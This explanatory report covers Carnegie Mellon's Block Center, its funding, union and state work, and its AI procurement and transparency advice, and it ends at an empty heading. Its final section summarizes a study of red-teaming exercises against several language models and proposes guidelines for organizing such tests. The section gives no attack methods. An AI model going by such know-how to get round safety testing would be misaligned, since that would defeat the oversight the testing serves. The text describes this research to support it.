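# The Carnegie Mellon Block Center's AI policy briefs, convenings and recommendations

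## What the Block Center is and how it gives policy advice

The Block Center for Technology and Society is a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It studies how new technology affects work and public life, funds faculty research on those subjects, and tries to get the results to policymakers. Since 2019 the center and its affiliated professors have advised labor unions, the government of Pennsylvania, federal standards bodies and Congress. The center also wrote a memorandum of recommendations for the federal administration and Congress that took office in 2025.

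Much of this advice concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code, and much of it concerns procurement, the process by which a government chooses, contracts for and buys products. Public agencies often buy their AI systems from outside vendors, and they can set conditions in purchase contracts without waiting for a legislature to act. One important federal recipient of the advice is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards and guidance for companies and agencies.

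### Founding, funding and leadership

Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced the center on February 22, 2018, with a lead gift of $15 million from Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. Block, who earned two degrees at Carnegie Mellon in 1984, was then vice chairman, president and chief operating officer of the business-software company Salesforce. The center gives 2019 as its founding year. It is part of Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy.

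According to the 2018 announcement, the center would initially focus on the future of work. *For the Common Good*, a later Carnegie Mellon University account, lists the future of work and the responsible use of AI as the center's two focus areas. The AI work has its own program, the Responsible AI Initiative. The Block Center's *Responsible AI* page describes it as a university-wide initiative based at the center and supported by the School of Computer Science.

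Ramayya Krishnan, the founding faculty director, led the center until July 2025. Krishnan was also dean of Heinz College for that whole period, and held the deanship for more than 16 years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing the H. John Heinz III Dean of the Heinz College* (2025). While Krishnan was dean, the university appointed Steve Wray executive director to lead the center's operations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, became dean on July 1, 2025, and the university also named Martin interim faculty director of the center. Michael Luca had taken over by September 28, 2026, when Crow's *Tech policy is at a crossroads* (2026) called Luca the center's new director. Luca, an economist at Heinz College who studies the design of online information environments,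 is the first head of the center who is not also the college's dean.

The Block Center's *Our People* page lists a team of six, including two postdoctoral researchers and a master's student, and 115 affiliates at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities. Most of the expertise behind the center's advice therefore comes from professors who have their own departments, funders and opinions.

### The founder's industry ties and the rules on gifts

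Block made a career in selling business software, running North American sales and consulting at Oracle before joining Salesforce and later becoming its co-chief executive. The Block Center's *About Us* page lists Kelley as a vice president at Oracle and Block as founder and chief executive of Smith Point Capital, an investment firm. People in these positions can gain or lose money depending on how governments regulate and buy software.

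Block was also well connected inside the university before the center existed. The 2018 announcement describes Block as a member of the university's Board of Trustees, and the World Economic Forum's *Keith Block* profile also lists a seat on Heinz College's advisory board. These facts show that Block had an interest and a line of access, but not that Block changed any recommendation. Showing that would take more specific evidence, such as a draft that the center softened after Block commented on it, or a topic that it dropped.

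Carnegie Mellon's written rules give donors little formal power. The university's *Naming Gifts Policy* (2016), which was in force before the Block gift, gives a donor whose name goes on a center no right to determine how the fund is used, explicitly including research outcomes. The university's *Gift Acceptance, Counting and Reporting Policy* (2016) lets a donor choose which unit benefits, for what purpose, and whether the university spends the money or endows it, but otherwise gives the donor "no direct control". This policy also commits the university to refuse gifts that compromise academic freedom, and states that accepting a gift implies no endorsement of the donor's views or businesses.

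These rules apply to the whole university and do not cover informal influence, such as a director's reluctance to annoy a donor who might give again. The gift policy generally requires a formal agreement setting out the purpose and restrictions of any outright gift of $20,000 or more, so the Block agreement would be the best evidence of what the couple asked for. But the university does not disclose donors' giving information without their consent.

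Industry has also had a voice in the center through its advisers. An undated list, Carnegie Mellon University's *External Advisory Committee*, names 17 people. Seven work for companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Netflix and Accenture. One member, Amanda Ballantyne, comes from organized labor, as executive director of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions. The others come mostly from universities, nonprofits and former public office. The committee's role is to advise, and its makeup doesn't prove influence any more than the founder's career does, but it suggests whose objections the center would hear early.

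But the center's output offers some evidence of independence. In 2026 it published recommendations from a privacy forum that would make large platforms and AI developers "information fiduciaries", with a legal duty to act in their users' best interests. Few technology companies would welcome that duty. The proposal is weak evidence of independence from Salesforce, however, because that donor mainly sells software to businesses and does not run a consumer platform.

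### Whose view a document states

The center's advice reaches policymakers by several routes, and they differ in who is speaking.

| Route | Who produces it | Whose view it states |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and memoranda | Center staff and faculty | The center's, if it issues the document as an institution; otherwise the named authors' |
| Commissioned analysis | Faculty or staff, for a client | The authors', on a question the client chose |
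| Testimony | An individual professor | The professor's |
| Briefings and classes | Faculty or staff | The presenter's |
| Convening papers | Center staff, from the discussion at an event | The participants', as staff summarize them |
| Seed-funded research | Faculty teams | The research team's |

Jodi Forlizzi, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon and an adviser to the Block Center, gave US senators four recommendations on AI at work in her testimony. The center reports this on its AI news page, but the recommendations are hers, not the center's. The same page features a Washington meeting on evaluating generative AI. A different Carnegie Mellon program, the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies, sponsored the meeting and organized it with three outside partners. Briefings include "AI 101", a program that explains AI and its effects on society to unions,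 journalists and government representatives.

It is harder to tell whose views convening papers represent. A convening is a workshop, conference or forum that brings researchers together with officials, companies, unions or community groups. The center promises an "evidence-based, nonpartisan venue" in its current series, the *Block Tech Policy Forums*. At the privacy forum, nine of the twelve panelists came from other universities. The center then published findings and recommendations that, in its words, "emerged" from the day, including limits on companies' reliance on user consent and mandatory impact assessments for AI systems that use personal data. It does not record which panelists backed which proposal, or whether anyone objected. It does credit its next synthesis, on recommendation algorithms, to the Block Center team. So the opinions come from the participants, but the center chooses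 the participants and words the conclusions. Such a paper is something the center was willing to publish, but it may not be the center's considered position.

The list of publications on the center's website needs the most care. The Block Center's *Public Policy Reports* page collects work by affiliated faculty and members of the advisory board, and most of the prominent items come from bodies that the center does not control:

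- The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had 96 independent experts as authors. One of them, Hoda Heidari, is a Carnegie Mellon professor. The report reviews evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI and deliberately recommends no specific policies.
- *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* is a report of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government. The center's link to it is through Tom Mitchell, its chief technologist, and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist on its advisory board.
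- *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2024, appears because Mitchell and Eric Horvitz contributed to it. Horvitz sat on the advisory board and is Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

The page dates the National Academies report to November 2025, but it came out in 2024. The entry sits between one for January 2025 and one for October 2024, so the year looks like a typo. None of these reports represents the Block Center's position. They are good evidence that people close to the center sit on serious panels, but not that the center itself has advised anyone.

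### The Seed Fund

The center also funds research that may lead to advice later. Its impact report for 2019–2024 gives the Seed Fund's total for that period as $2.4 million, and the 2024–25 edition of the Block Center's *Call for Proposals* gives the average past award as approximately $50,000. These figures suggest about 48 projects, but the available sources support only a rough count of around fifty. The impact report's text and graphic appear to give different numbers. The Block Center's *Block Seed Fund Awards* page has at least 54 entries from before the 2026–27 round, but it seems to include awards made after the report's period, and it lists one project on automation in the hospitality industry twice under the same title.

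For 2024–25, teams could request up to $80,000 from the center for a year's work. The money could pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, data, travel or a convening, but not for faculty salaries. Applicants had to explain their project's policy relevance and were asked to consider which policy organization might want the findings. The center's faculty leadership and staff judged proposals on scientific quality, fit with the center's priorities, the team, feasibility, and the chance of attracting more funding. The criteria did not include an agency's commitment to use the results. The center therefore has considerable influence over which questions it funds, while the research teams are responsible for their findings.

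The $2.4 million funded projects on a wide range of subjects, including breast cancer screening, the statistics of election audits, high-frequency stock trading, and brain-monitoring electrodes that work poorly on coarse and curly hair. It was therefore not a budget for AI policy advice. Some projects were designed for a particular user from the start, such as an analysis for Pennsylvania's sentencing commission and the hospitality research with the union UNITE HERE. Heidari's project on how city governments buy AI was meant to produce templates, checklists and training materials for public use.

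At least four other projects set out to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide published in January 2023. These mostly show NIST's influence on Carnegie Mellon. A project led by Ken Holstein, on letting communities design the tests for AI systems that affect them, also proposed to work with NIST on the agency's own efforts in that area, so it could have influenced NIST as well.

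### What counts as uptake

When Krishnan stepped down, Carnegie Mellon University credited the center's work with "shaping federal AI guidance" and informing labor policy. The announcement does not identify the guidance or any passage in it that came from the center. Such claims are common in universities' accounts of their own policy work and may well be true, but readers cannot check them without more detail.

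A stricter standard is uptake, which means documented use of a recommendation by the body that received it. Meetings and briefings do not count, however senior the audience. Showing uptake requires a recommendation specific enough to recognize, proof that the recipient had it before making a decision, and a document in which the recipient cites or adopts it, such as an executive order, technical standard, contract clause or bill.

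A later policy that merely resembles the advice does not qualify either. Many organizations were giving governments similar advice about AI in the same years, so a rule requiring, say, human review of automated decisions could have come from any of them. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order on the state's use of generative AI in a Carnegie Mellon building on September 20, 2023, and the center displays a photograph of the signing. The choice of venue is decent evidence that the state and the university had a working relationship, but it isn't evidence of who supplied the order's contents.

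The impact report for 2019–2024 deserves the same caution. It is the center's account of itself, and the center has more reason to tell donors and university leaders about its successes than about advice that nobody took. The report is a reasonable source for what the center spent, the events it held and the documents it wrote. Records kept by those who received the advice, and accounts by outsiders with no stake in the center's reputation, are better evidence of whether any of this work changed a decision.

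This standard will miss some influence. Officials take advice in conversation and seldom write down where an idea came from, and a briefing may leave no text to compare with a later policy. The absence of a record that officials used the center's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice had no effect, especially where the center worked mainly by talking to people.

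## Advice to unions and to Pennsylvania's government since 2020

The center's union work grew out of its ties to the AFL-CIO. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the center has worked with the federation's technology institute since its founding and has hosted union leaders on campus to learn about faculty research. The center also studied hotel technology with UNITE HERE, the largest hospitality union in the US, and analyzed AI for IATSE, which represents behind-the-scenes workers in theater, film and television.

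### The hotel study with UNITE HERE

Jodi Forlizzi led the hotel study at Carnegie Mellon, with researchers from several other universities and staff from the union UNITE HERE. The National Science Foundation funded it. UNITE HERE (2023) told the Senate that it believed it was the first union to share a foundation grant. The center dates the workshops and interviews to 2020 and 2021, while the team's main paper gives 2020–2022.

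*Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) is based on research with 75 hotel housekeepers, all women and union members. Sixty-nine took part in three 90-minute workshops, where the researchers asked how work had changed since their hotels adopted an app that assigns rooms. The researchers followed up on recurring topics in interviews. Five housekeepers who knew the app well then joined one-on-one design sessions, in which they proposed changes and reviewed mock-ups.

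Before the app, a housekeeper received a paper list in the morning and cleaned the rooms in any order she liked. Most of the participants' hotels had set the app to fix the order. The housekeepers said the app created extra work. They walked between distant rooms and changed floors more often, and they had to enter their location and their start and stop times. Front desk staff sometimes entered the same guest request twice, which could send a housekeeper back to a room she had already served. The app also gave no credit for some work, such as bringing towels to guests whose rooms were not on a housekeeper's list.

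Some housekeepers also used the app's messages to show that missing linen, not slow work, had kept them from finishing a room. Others used the app to check whether a new assignment would take them over the daily limit in their contract.

UNITE HERE collected more direct evidence by asking more than 100 housekeepers to record their daily assignments. In one case, the software had a housekeeper switch between two floors four times while cleaning 11 rooms, and change wings another three times. In other cases, it put the rooms of departing guests, which need the heaviest cleaning, at the start of the shift. Housekeepers who choose their own order usually alternate these rooms with easier ones to rest their muscles. The union blamed the way managers had configured the software rather than the software itself.

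The evidence on the second system, an automatic bartender, is much thinner. A project poster by Forlizzi (2022), *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation*, lists a workshop on the machines with casino staff but gives no sample size. It combines the findings with those from workshops on housekeeping and stadium food orders. Across all three, the team found that technology shifted labor between workers, made physical work more intense and left less time for talking with customers. A trade-press report by Guszkowski (2023), *In Las Vegas, foodservice workers push back on spread of tech*, gives an example of labor shifting between workers. At some bars in the Bellagio casino, cocktail servers now press a button on a machine to make drinks that bartenders used to mix.

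The study gives a believable account of how such systems create work, but it can't show how common the problem is, because the union recruited the housekeepers and most of them were active in changing their workplaces. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that some housekeepers struggle with the app's basic functions. They studied workers' perceptions and did not measure distance walked or time lost. The union's logs come closer to measurement, but the union chose which cases to present to senators. Better evidence may come from a national survey of housekeepers, which the Russell Sage Foundation is supporting with a $75,000 grant to Forlizzi and four colleagues.

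The design sessions also showed a limit to what better software can do. Some housekeepers first suggested a button for rejecting extra rooms. When they saw the mock-up, they concluded that anyone who used it would risk her job, and that a refused room would go to a coworker. They preferred smaller changes, such as a note from the supervisor explaining a rush job, a way to record why a room was unfinished, and the ability to reorder their own lists.

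*Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025) later examined a workplace where workers had gained some of this. It draws on interviews with 60 people in May 2023 at a West Coast hotel where union bargaining had produced app settings that gave housekeepers more autonomy, including control over the order of their rooms. The app still strained working relationships. Some workers felt torn about entering a request because the software would turn it into an order for a colleague. The study covered one hotel with fairly careful managers, so the problems may well be worse elsewhere.

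### What the union did with the research

UNITE HERE had a technology program before the hotel study began. It started bargaining over new technology nationally in 2018, and by late 2023 it had won contract language covering more than half of its members. Fortune describes one early result, a contract that requires Marriott to give workers 165 days' notice of new technology. That clause followed a strike in 2018, so the study cannot have produced it.

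The research led to a training program in Las Vegas. In July 2024 the Culinary Union (2024), UNITE HERE's Nevada affiliate, announced that a local hospitality academy would teach trainees to use a housekeeping app from the software company Amadeus. The union called the partnership "the result of work by researchers from five universities", including Carnegie Mellon, and its leader thanked the researchers for bringing the parties together. The researchers were to help evaluate and revise the course over the following year.

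The announcement is good evidence that the research was used, because a recipient credited the researchers with a specific change. The change also fits the study's findings, since workers had complained about poor training on new systems. But the announcement credits the university team and does not mention the Block Center. It also describes a plan, so it can't show whether trainees found the app easier to use or got better jobs.

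### Forlizzi's four recommendations to the Senate

Forlizzi took the hotel research to Washington on October 24, 2023, at one of the AI Insight Forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized to inform legislation. In the written testimony, Forlizzi (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate*, made four recommendations:

1. Bring workers into the design, development, training and deployment of AI. In the hotel study, housekeepers, the managers who assigned rooms, hotel executives and the software maker all described the same work differently. A developer who hears only from the buyer will miss problems that the housekeeper could have pointed out.
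2. Fund federal research on how to develop AI that works for workers over the long term, and find out which lessons carry over between workplaces. Forlizzi's earlier research had followed a robot doing the same job in two identical hospital wings. Staff caring for cancer patients and staff caring for new mothers saw it very differently, because their work was different.
3. Consider harms from the start of product development. Teams should ask who benefits from a product, whose data it uses and who could get hurt while they are still choosing what to build.
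4. Make digital literacy training widely available, particularly to older workers. Existing programs help people into their first jobs, but they often fall short over a long career.

The first and fourth recommendations are based most directly on the hotel study, while the third draws mainly on other research about software teams. Forlizzi also made a business case for the recommendations, telling senators that nearly 85% of companies' AI projects fail before deployment. The footnote for that figure cites a newspaper article about layoffs at Amazon, an odd source for a failure rate across companies, so the number deserves little weight, but the argument for consulting workers doesn't depend on it.

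A week later, in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told a separate workforce forum that AI could create opportunities if workers were "front and center" in its development and deployment. This closely resembles Forlizzi's first recommendation. But UNITE HERE had asked for worker-centered design at the same forum, and Schumer was summing up what participants had said. The remark therefore can't be credited to Forlizzi, and it had no legal force.

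### The framework for IATSE

According to the Block Center, the union IATSE asked it in early 2024 to assemble faculty who could analyze how AI would affect jobs in the entertainment industry. Center staff reviewed the existing literature, then convened three faculty groups, on technology, intellectual property and governance. The team met several times with the union leaders most involved in technology and produced a framework describing how AI affects IATSE members' work, which leaders could use in contract negotiations.

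According to the center's account, IATSE and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, reached a memorandum of understanding in August 2024. But the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) had already described the deal's AI terms on July 1. The new contract took effect in August.

Members received a fuller list in IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024). Its main AI provisions are:

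- Work that an employer assigns to an employee using AI remains under the union contract.
- No employee has to write prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee.
- Employees can ask to consult the producer about AI use. Producers can refuse to allow AI in an employee's work, and must negotiate a rental fee if employees use their own AI systems.
- Employers cover employees' legal liability from using AI, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct.
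- Employers need separate written consent to scan an employee, and cannot make consent a condition of employment.
- A joint committee will develop AI training, and the union can call regular meetings with the companies.
- With very limited exceptions, employers must negotiate over AI's effects on employees.

The union gained a say over the consequences of AI use but cannot veto the technology. A signed letter in the Editors Guild's *2024 2027 IA Basic Agreement* recognizes producers' right to use AI and lets them test AI systems temporarily under working conditions.

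The available evidence does not link any of these terms to Carnegie Mellon's framework. The center describes the framework only in general terms and quotes no contract language from it, so there is no specific proposal to compare with the agreement. The closest evidence of a link is the signed letter, which says that the AI article resulted from extensive discussions between the parties, "including with their respective experts". The union's experts could have included Carnegie Mellon faculty, but the letter doesn't name them.

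Several terms also match positions that the union held before it approached the center. In its *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023), IATSE had already committed to research, education and collective bargaining on AI. It also asserted members' right to adequate training, according to British Cinematographer's *IATSE announces core principles for AI in entertainment*, and the new committee is meant to provide that training. In November 2023, a union official told senators that AI should not lead to job losses and that IATSE was studying how to adapt its contracts (Holtgrewe, 2023, *Written Statement*). Holtgrewe also noted that AI had been the last issue settled in that year's writers' and actors' strikes. IATSE therefore entered bargaining with its own goals and two recent settlements to learn from.

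Even if the union's lawyers wrote every clause, the framework may have helped its negotiators, who represented more than 80 crafts, by showing which tasks AI threatened. A copy of the framework, or a negotiator's account of how the union used it, would largely settle the question.

### The workforce conferences of 2022 and 2024

The center also convened conferences on workforce policy in October 2022 and October 2024. Their most useful finding for people designing training programs was that the quality of a person's first job after training often matters more than the particular training. Someone who learns the right skills may still benefit little if that job has low pay and no prospects.

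This finding complicates the advice to expand digital literacy training. By this standard, the Las Vegas academy has an advantage over a stand-alone computer course because it works with the union and 37 Strip properties that might hire its trainees. The finding also suggests that funders should judge programs by the jobs people get and keep, not by how many finish the course. But it came out of a convening, so it carries less weight than a study comparing similar workers who had different training and placements. The center returned to training in its later advice to Washington, which included a "GI Bill" for AI, named after the law that paid for veterans' education.

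### Pennsylvania: from the pandemic to generative AI

The center began working with Pennsylvania in 2020, on a dashboard to help the state decide how to reopen during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governor Tom Wolf's reopening plan that spring included a Carnegie Mellon decision tool that weighed factors such as case numbers, hospital capacity and population density. The tool only informed the governor's decisions, but its inclusion in the plan is stronger evidence of use than exists for most of the center's advice.

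The work on generative AI took place under Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro. Shapiro's executive order of September 2023 set principles for state agencies' use of the technology and created a governing board to oversee it. The center later ran workshops for the board, and Carnegie Mellon students produced guides. The workshops gave the center direct access to the officials writing the state's rules, but that access alone doesn't show that the officials adopted its advice.

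The state also piloted ChatGPT with about 175 employees in 14 agencies. Its 2025 report on the pilot put the average time saved at 95 minutes on days when employees used the tool. That figure relies on employees' own estimates, and people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. Even an accurate figure would measure the effect of the software and how the state introduced it, not whether the center's workshops helped.

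### Unlocking AI for Public Good

The center's most visible event with the state was a one-day conference it convened with Heinz College and the Shapiro administration. Carnegie Mellon University's *Unlocking AI For Public Good* gives the agenda but no date. The agenda lists Kirsten Martin as dean of Heinz College, so the conference took place after Martin took that post in July 2025.

Akbar Hossain, Pennsylvania's secretary of policy and planning, spoke at the start and end of the event, and two other state officials moderated the panels. Carnegie Mellon University's *Heinz College and Block Center convene local leaders* quotes Lieutenant Governor Austin Davis as saying, "The Commonwealth cannot do this work alone."

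Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the discussion, *Unlocking AI for Public Good*, is fairly general. Faculty on the first panel, including Forlizzi, argued that public agencies should fit AI to real problems, use good data, consult the people affected and have clear guidance for buying systems. They thought AI could help agencies intervene earlier in mental health and homelessness. Speakers on the second panel, mostly from workforce and business groups, wanted more support for rural and underserved areas so that AI would not widen existing gaps. The summary records no commitment by the state to act on these proposals. The day ended with a showcase of ways to work with Carnegie Mellon, so the event also promoted the university to a potential partner and client.

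The center planned an AI Readiness Toolkit and a conference report. Neither appears on the university's three pages about the event. The discussion summary covers some of what a report would, but it is only a few paragraphs long and has no procedure for an agency to follow. A toolkit could be more useful to officials than another conference, and it would make the center's influence easier to check.

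## Generative AI, federal standards and Congress, 2023–2024

The center's federal work on AI began with NIST's AI RMF. The framework is general enough for both a hospital and a bank, so neither will find instructions in it for its own case. In July 2023 the center and NIST held a two-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon on putting the framework into practice. A paper followed in November, Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*. It describes the framework's four functions:

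- Govern: set the organization's rules and practices for managing risk. These apply throughout the other three functions.
- Map: work out what the system does, where people will use it, and what benefits and risks follow.
- Measure: analyze those risks, using both numbers and qualitative evidence.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

### The road-repair tool

One case from the workshop concerned AI tools that monitor paved roads to help city staff decide which to repair first. City employees noticed that their tool tended to favor streets in the wealthiest neighborhoods. The developers would not share their proprietary code, which made it hard to find out why.

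The paper says that the AI RMF can help identify such problems but doesn't explain how. One approach would start with Govern, under which the city would make an official responsible for the tool and decide what vendors must disclose. Under Map, staff would ask who depends on the repairs and whether the tool's data covers poor neighborhoods as well as it covers rich ones. To measure the problem, inspectors could rate a sample of streets in both kinds of neighborhood and compare their ratings with the tool's. They wouldn't need the tool's code to do this, although the code might explain a gap. The city could then manage the risk by correcting the rankings, letting staff override them, or dropping the tool.

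Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh's *RFI for Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a later comment to the federal government, describes what appears to be the same case. A city had hired a company to grade its streets and planned to spend bond money on those with the lowest scores. A council member noticed that the recommended spending would go to some of the wealthiest districts, and the city discovered only then that the grades came from a proprietary AI model. Officials thought they had bought a professional service, not software, so they had no reason to start any of the four steps.

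### Using public purchasing to demand evidence

The November paper has four themes. The first two are evaluating AI in the social setting where people use it and writing procurement guidelines for the public sector. The third is involving more of the people whom AI affects, including those who don't think of themselves as tech-savvy. Workshop participants demonstrated role-playing exercises and a method that lets communities comment on AI development through comic stories. The fourth theme is practical education and training, especially for public and nonprofit organizations with little money.

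Procurement is the most concrete of these. Agencies already attach strict conditions to their spending, and the paper argues that they should also require vendors to show how they manage risk. That requirement matters most for off-the-shelf products, which buyers usually can't inspect. In the road case, the city could have demanded test results by neighborhood before signing a contract.

The paper's example of existing practice is less convincing. It suggests the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, but links to a program for drones, which is a loose model for judging whether software treats neighborhoods fairly.

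Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor who co-wrote the paper, had already given a fuller version of the argument to the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on September 14, 2023. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) told senators that organizations too often shop for "AI" before they have defined the problem. Developers make hundreds of choices about what a system should optimize, so if an agency doesn't state its goals, the vendor makes decisions that belong to policymakers and the public. In lending, for example, someone has to decide whether it is worse to reject an applicant who would have repaid or to approve one who won't, and how much worse.

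In his testimony, Ghani recommended buying AI for specific uses, involving affected communities from the start, and training procurement staff. He also proposed common templates for requests for proposals. Vendors would have to explain what their system optimizes, whom it fails, how long its trials lasted, and how to compare it with the human process it would replace. Before an agency deployed the system, they would also have to show in a trial that it met the agency's goals.

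### How cities actually buy AI

The center's Responsible AI Seed Fund then supported research that complicates this argument. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in IT or innovation departments. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

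The cities often acquired AI without the formal process in which officials score competing bids and negotiate a contract. Employees bought cheap subscriptions with government purchasing cards, used free tools, accepted donated software, or joined a contract that another government had signed. In some cities, purchases below a certain price got almost no central review because the rules treated them as low-risk, though even a free transcription tool can pass residents' information to its vendor. Most proposed reforms, such as new questions for bidders, apply only to the formal process and would not cover AI acquired in these other ways.

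Even when cities asked the right questions, vendors sometimes refused to answer, often citing intellectual property. Some would not say whether they would train their models on city data, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. One city had to create its own measures for a gunshot-detection system because the vendor supplied neither evaluations nor guidance on how to do them. Another city rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". That city's policy required an AI review before a purchase could be approved. Elsewhere, reviewers often lacked the power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

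The November paper had relied heavily on governments' purchasing power to protect the public. Johnson and colleagues questioned whether that power is enough, and raised direct regulation of vendors as another approach. Their finding that most AI bypasses formal bidding comes from interviews, not a count of purchases, and the sample leans toward large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts. Still, it identifies a practical gap, since a city with excellent contract terms can acquire much of its AI without negotiating a contract.

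The study may also have changed what some cities did. After the interviews, the researchers shared educational material, and they report that these conversations often led cities to join peer networks, revise procurement practices or adopt new AI policies. The cities are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this, and cities that agreed to take part may have been planning changes anyway. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues later wrote guidance for local governments in *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (2025).

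The team had already sent early findings to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies buy and use technology. The comment of April 26, 2024, on behalf of the Responsible AI Initiative and a University of Pittsburgh institute, drew on 17 interviews in six cities. It recommended that:

- vendors notify agencies when they add AI to a product that the agency already uses;
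- agencies be able, where appropriate, to switch off the new features without losing the original product;
- procurement staff ask contractors whether they will use AI, even when the contract isn't for technology.

The street-grading case shows why the third proposal matters. This comment is some of the center's federal advice that is easiest to check, because it is specific and dated and went to an office that was asking for help with its rules.

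### Krishnan's testimony on transparency

Two days before Ghani's appearance, Krishnan testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Krishnan (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that leading vendors were unwilling to disclose where their training data came from or how they had tried to prevent harmful responses. Krishnan asked Congress to:

1. Require all federal agencies to use the AI RMF when they design, buy, use or manage AI.
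2. Require all AI models that produce content, including open-source models, to label it with watermarks and information about its origin. Developers would also have to provide a tool for detecting the labels.
3. Require standard documentation of how developers built their models, which an outside auditor could verify, and a validation report for any AI system in a high-stakes use.
4. Set up an AI lead response team, or ALRT, to catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend solutions.

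The first proposal would have made a voluntary framework mandatory within the federal government. The second would have required more than the technology could reliably do. Krishnan acknowledged that AI-generated text was still hard to watermark and that people would try to defeat any method. Users can also modify an open-source model to remove its watermark, so the rule would have been most effective for people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

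The proposed response team was modeled on the computer emergency response team, or CERT, which handles cybersecurity threats. The government established CERT at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*. Krishnan wanted Congress to build the new team through existing federally funded research centers, one of which, the Software Engineering Institute, is run by Carnegie Mellon. The university therefore stood to gain from the proposal. That interest is a reason to examine the idea carefully but not to dismiss it, because the university also had decades of relevant experience.

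Other witnesses at the same hearing also asked for transparency and urged Congress to make it mandatory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023), so a later transparency rule would be hard to trace to Krishnan's testimony. On September 27, Krishnan, Ghani, Heidari and Tom Mitchell also met members of the New Democrat Coalition's AI working group and the Problem Solvers Caucus, two congressional groups. Representative Susie Lee, a Carnegie Mellon graduate, facilitated the meetings. The university's account describes what the professors presented but identifies no resulting bill.

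### The red-teaming workshop

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed NIST to develop standards for red-teaming, which gave the center a more specific task to help with. Red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and harmful behavior in an AI system, often by acting as an adversary. NIST had until July 26, 2024, to produce guidelines.

In late February 2024, the center and the K&L Gates Initiative held a workshop to support that work. Speakers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face and universities. Elham Tabassi of NIST presented the agency's responsibilities under the order. The center's event page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, misdates the workshop to February 23, 2025, although its text places the event in February 2024.

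The paper from the workshop, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, came out in March 2024. Its most useful part is Heidari's account of six earlier exercises, which is based on *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024). That study examined tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus a public event at the DEFCON hacker conference. The researchers found the cases by searching reports and news stories, and companies may do more testing than they disclose.

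The exercises had little in common beyond the name. The testers included experts, crowdworkers, members of the public and, in some cases, language models. Goals were often as broad as finding "harmful" behavior. The breadth was meant to encourage wide exploration, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior they found. One team released 38,961 attacks, while others considered their findings too sensitive to share. Organizers often didn't explain what they had done to fix the problems.

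Heidari therefore proposed that guidelines should make organizers settle certain questions at each stage:

| Stage | Questions to settle |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model or product is the team testing, and with what safeguards? What threat and which specific weakness is it looking for? What would count as success? Who is on the team, and why? |
| During | How much time and computing power do testers have, and would a real attacker have more? What instructions, access to the model, methods and AI tools do they get? |
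| After | Who can read and verify the findings? Did the test meet its own criteria for success? Who will propose fixes? |

The meaning of a red-teaming result depends on how much time and access the testers had. If testers with one afternoon and ordinary user access find nothing, a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. A company that reports only that its model "passed red-teaming" hides the limits of the test.

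Workshop participants also wanted tests to cover whole systems. A language model is usually one part of a product, along with filters, instructions and connections to other data. Testing the model alone can miss failures that the other parts cause, or overstate risks that they block. The panelists gave the example of memorization, in which a model retains pieces of its training data, because the harm it does depends on the context. They recommended testing both the system and its components, but the paper's conclusion calls for testing the system "as opposed to individual components". The panelists' recommendation is better, because testing the components can help engineers find the cause of a failure.

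Heidari warned that red-teaming should not be the only focus of risk management or a replacement for it. In the AI RMF's terms, red-teaming mainly helps with measuring risk. It can't determine whether an agency should use a system at all, and it can't make a company fix the problems testers find. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mostly reassures people.

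### The voter's guide

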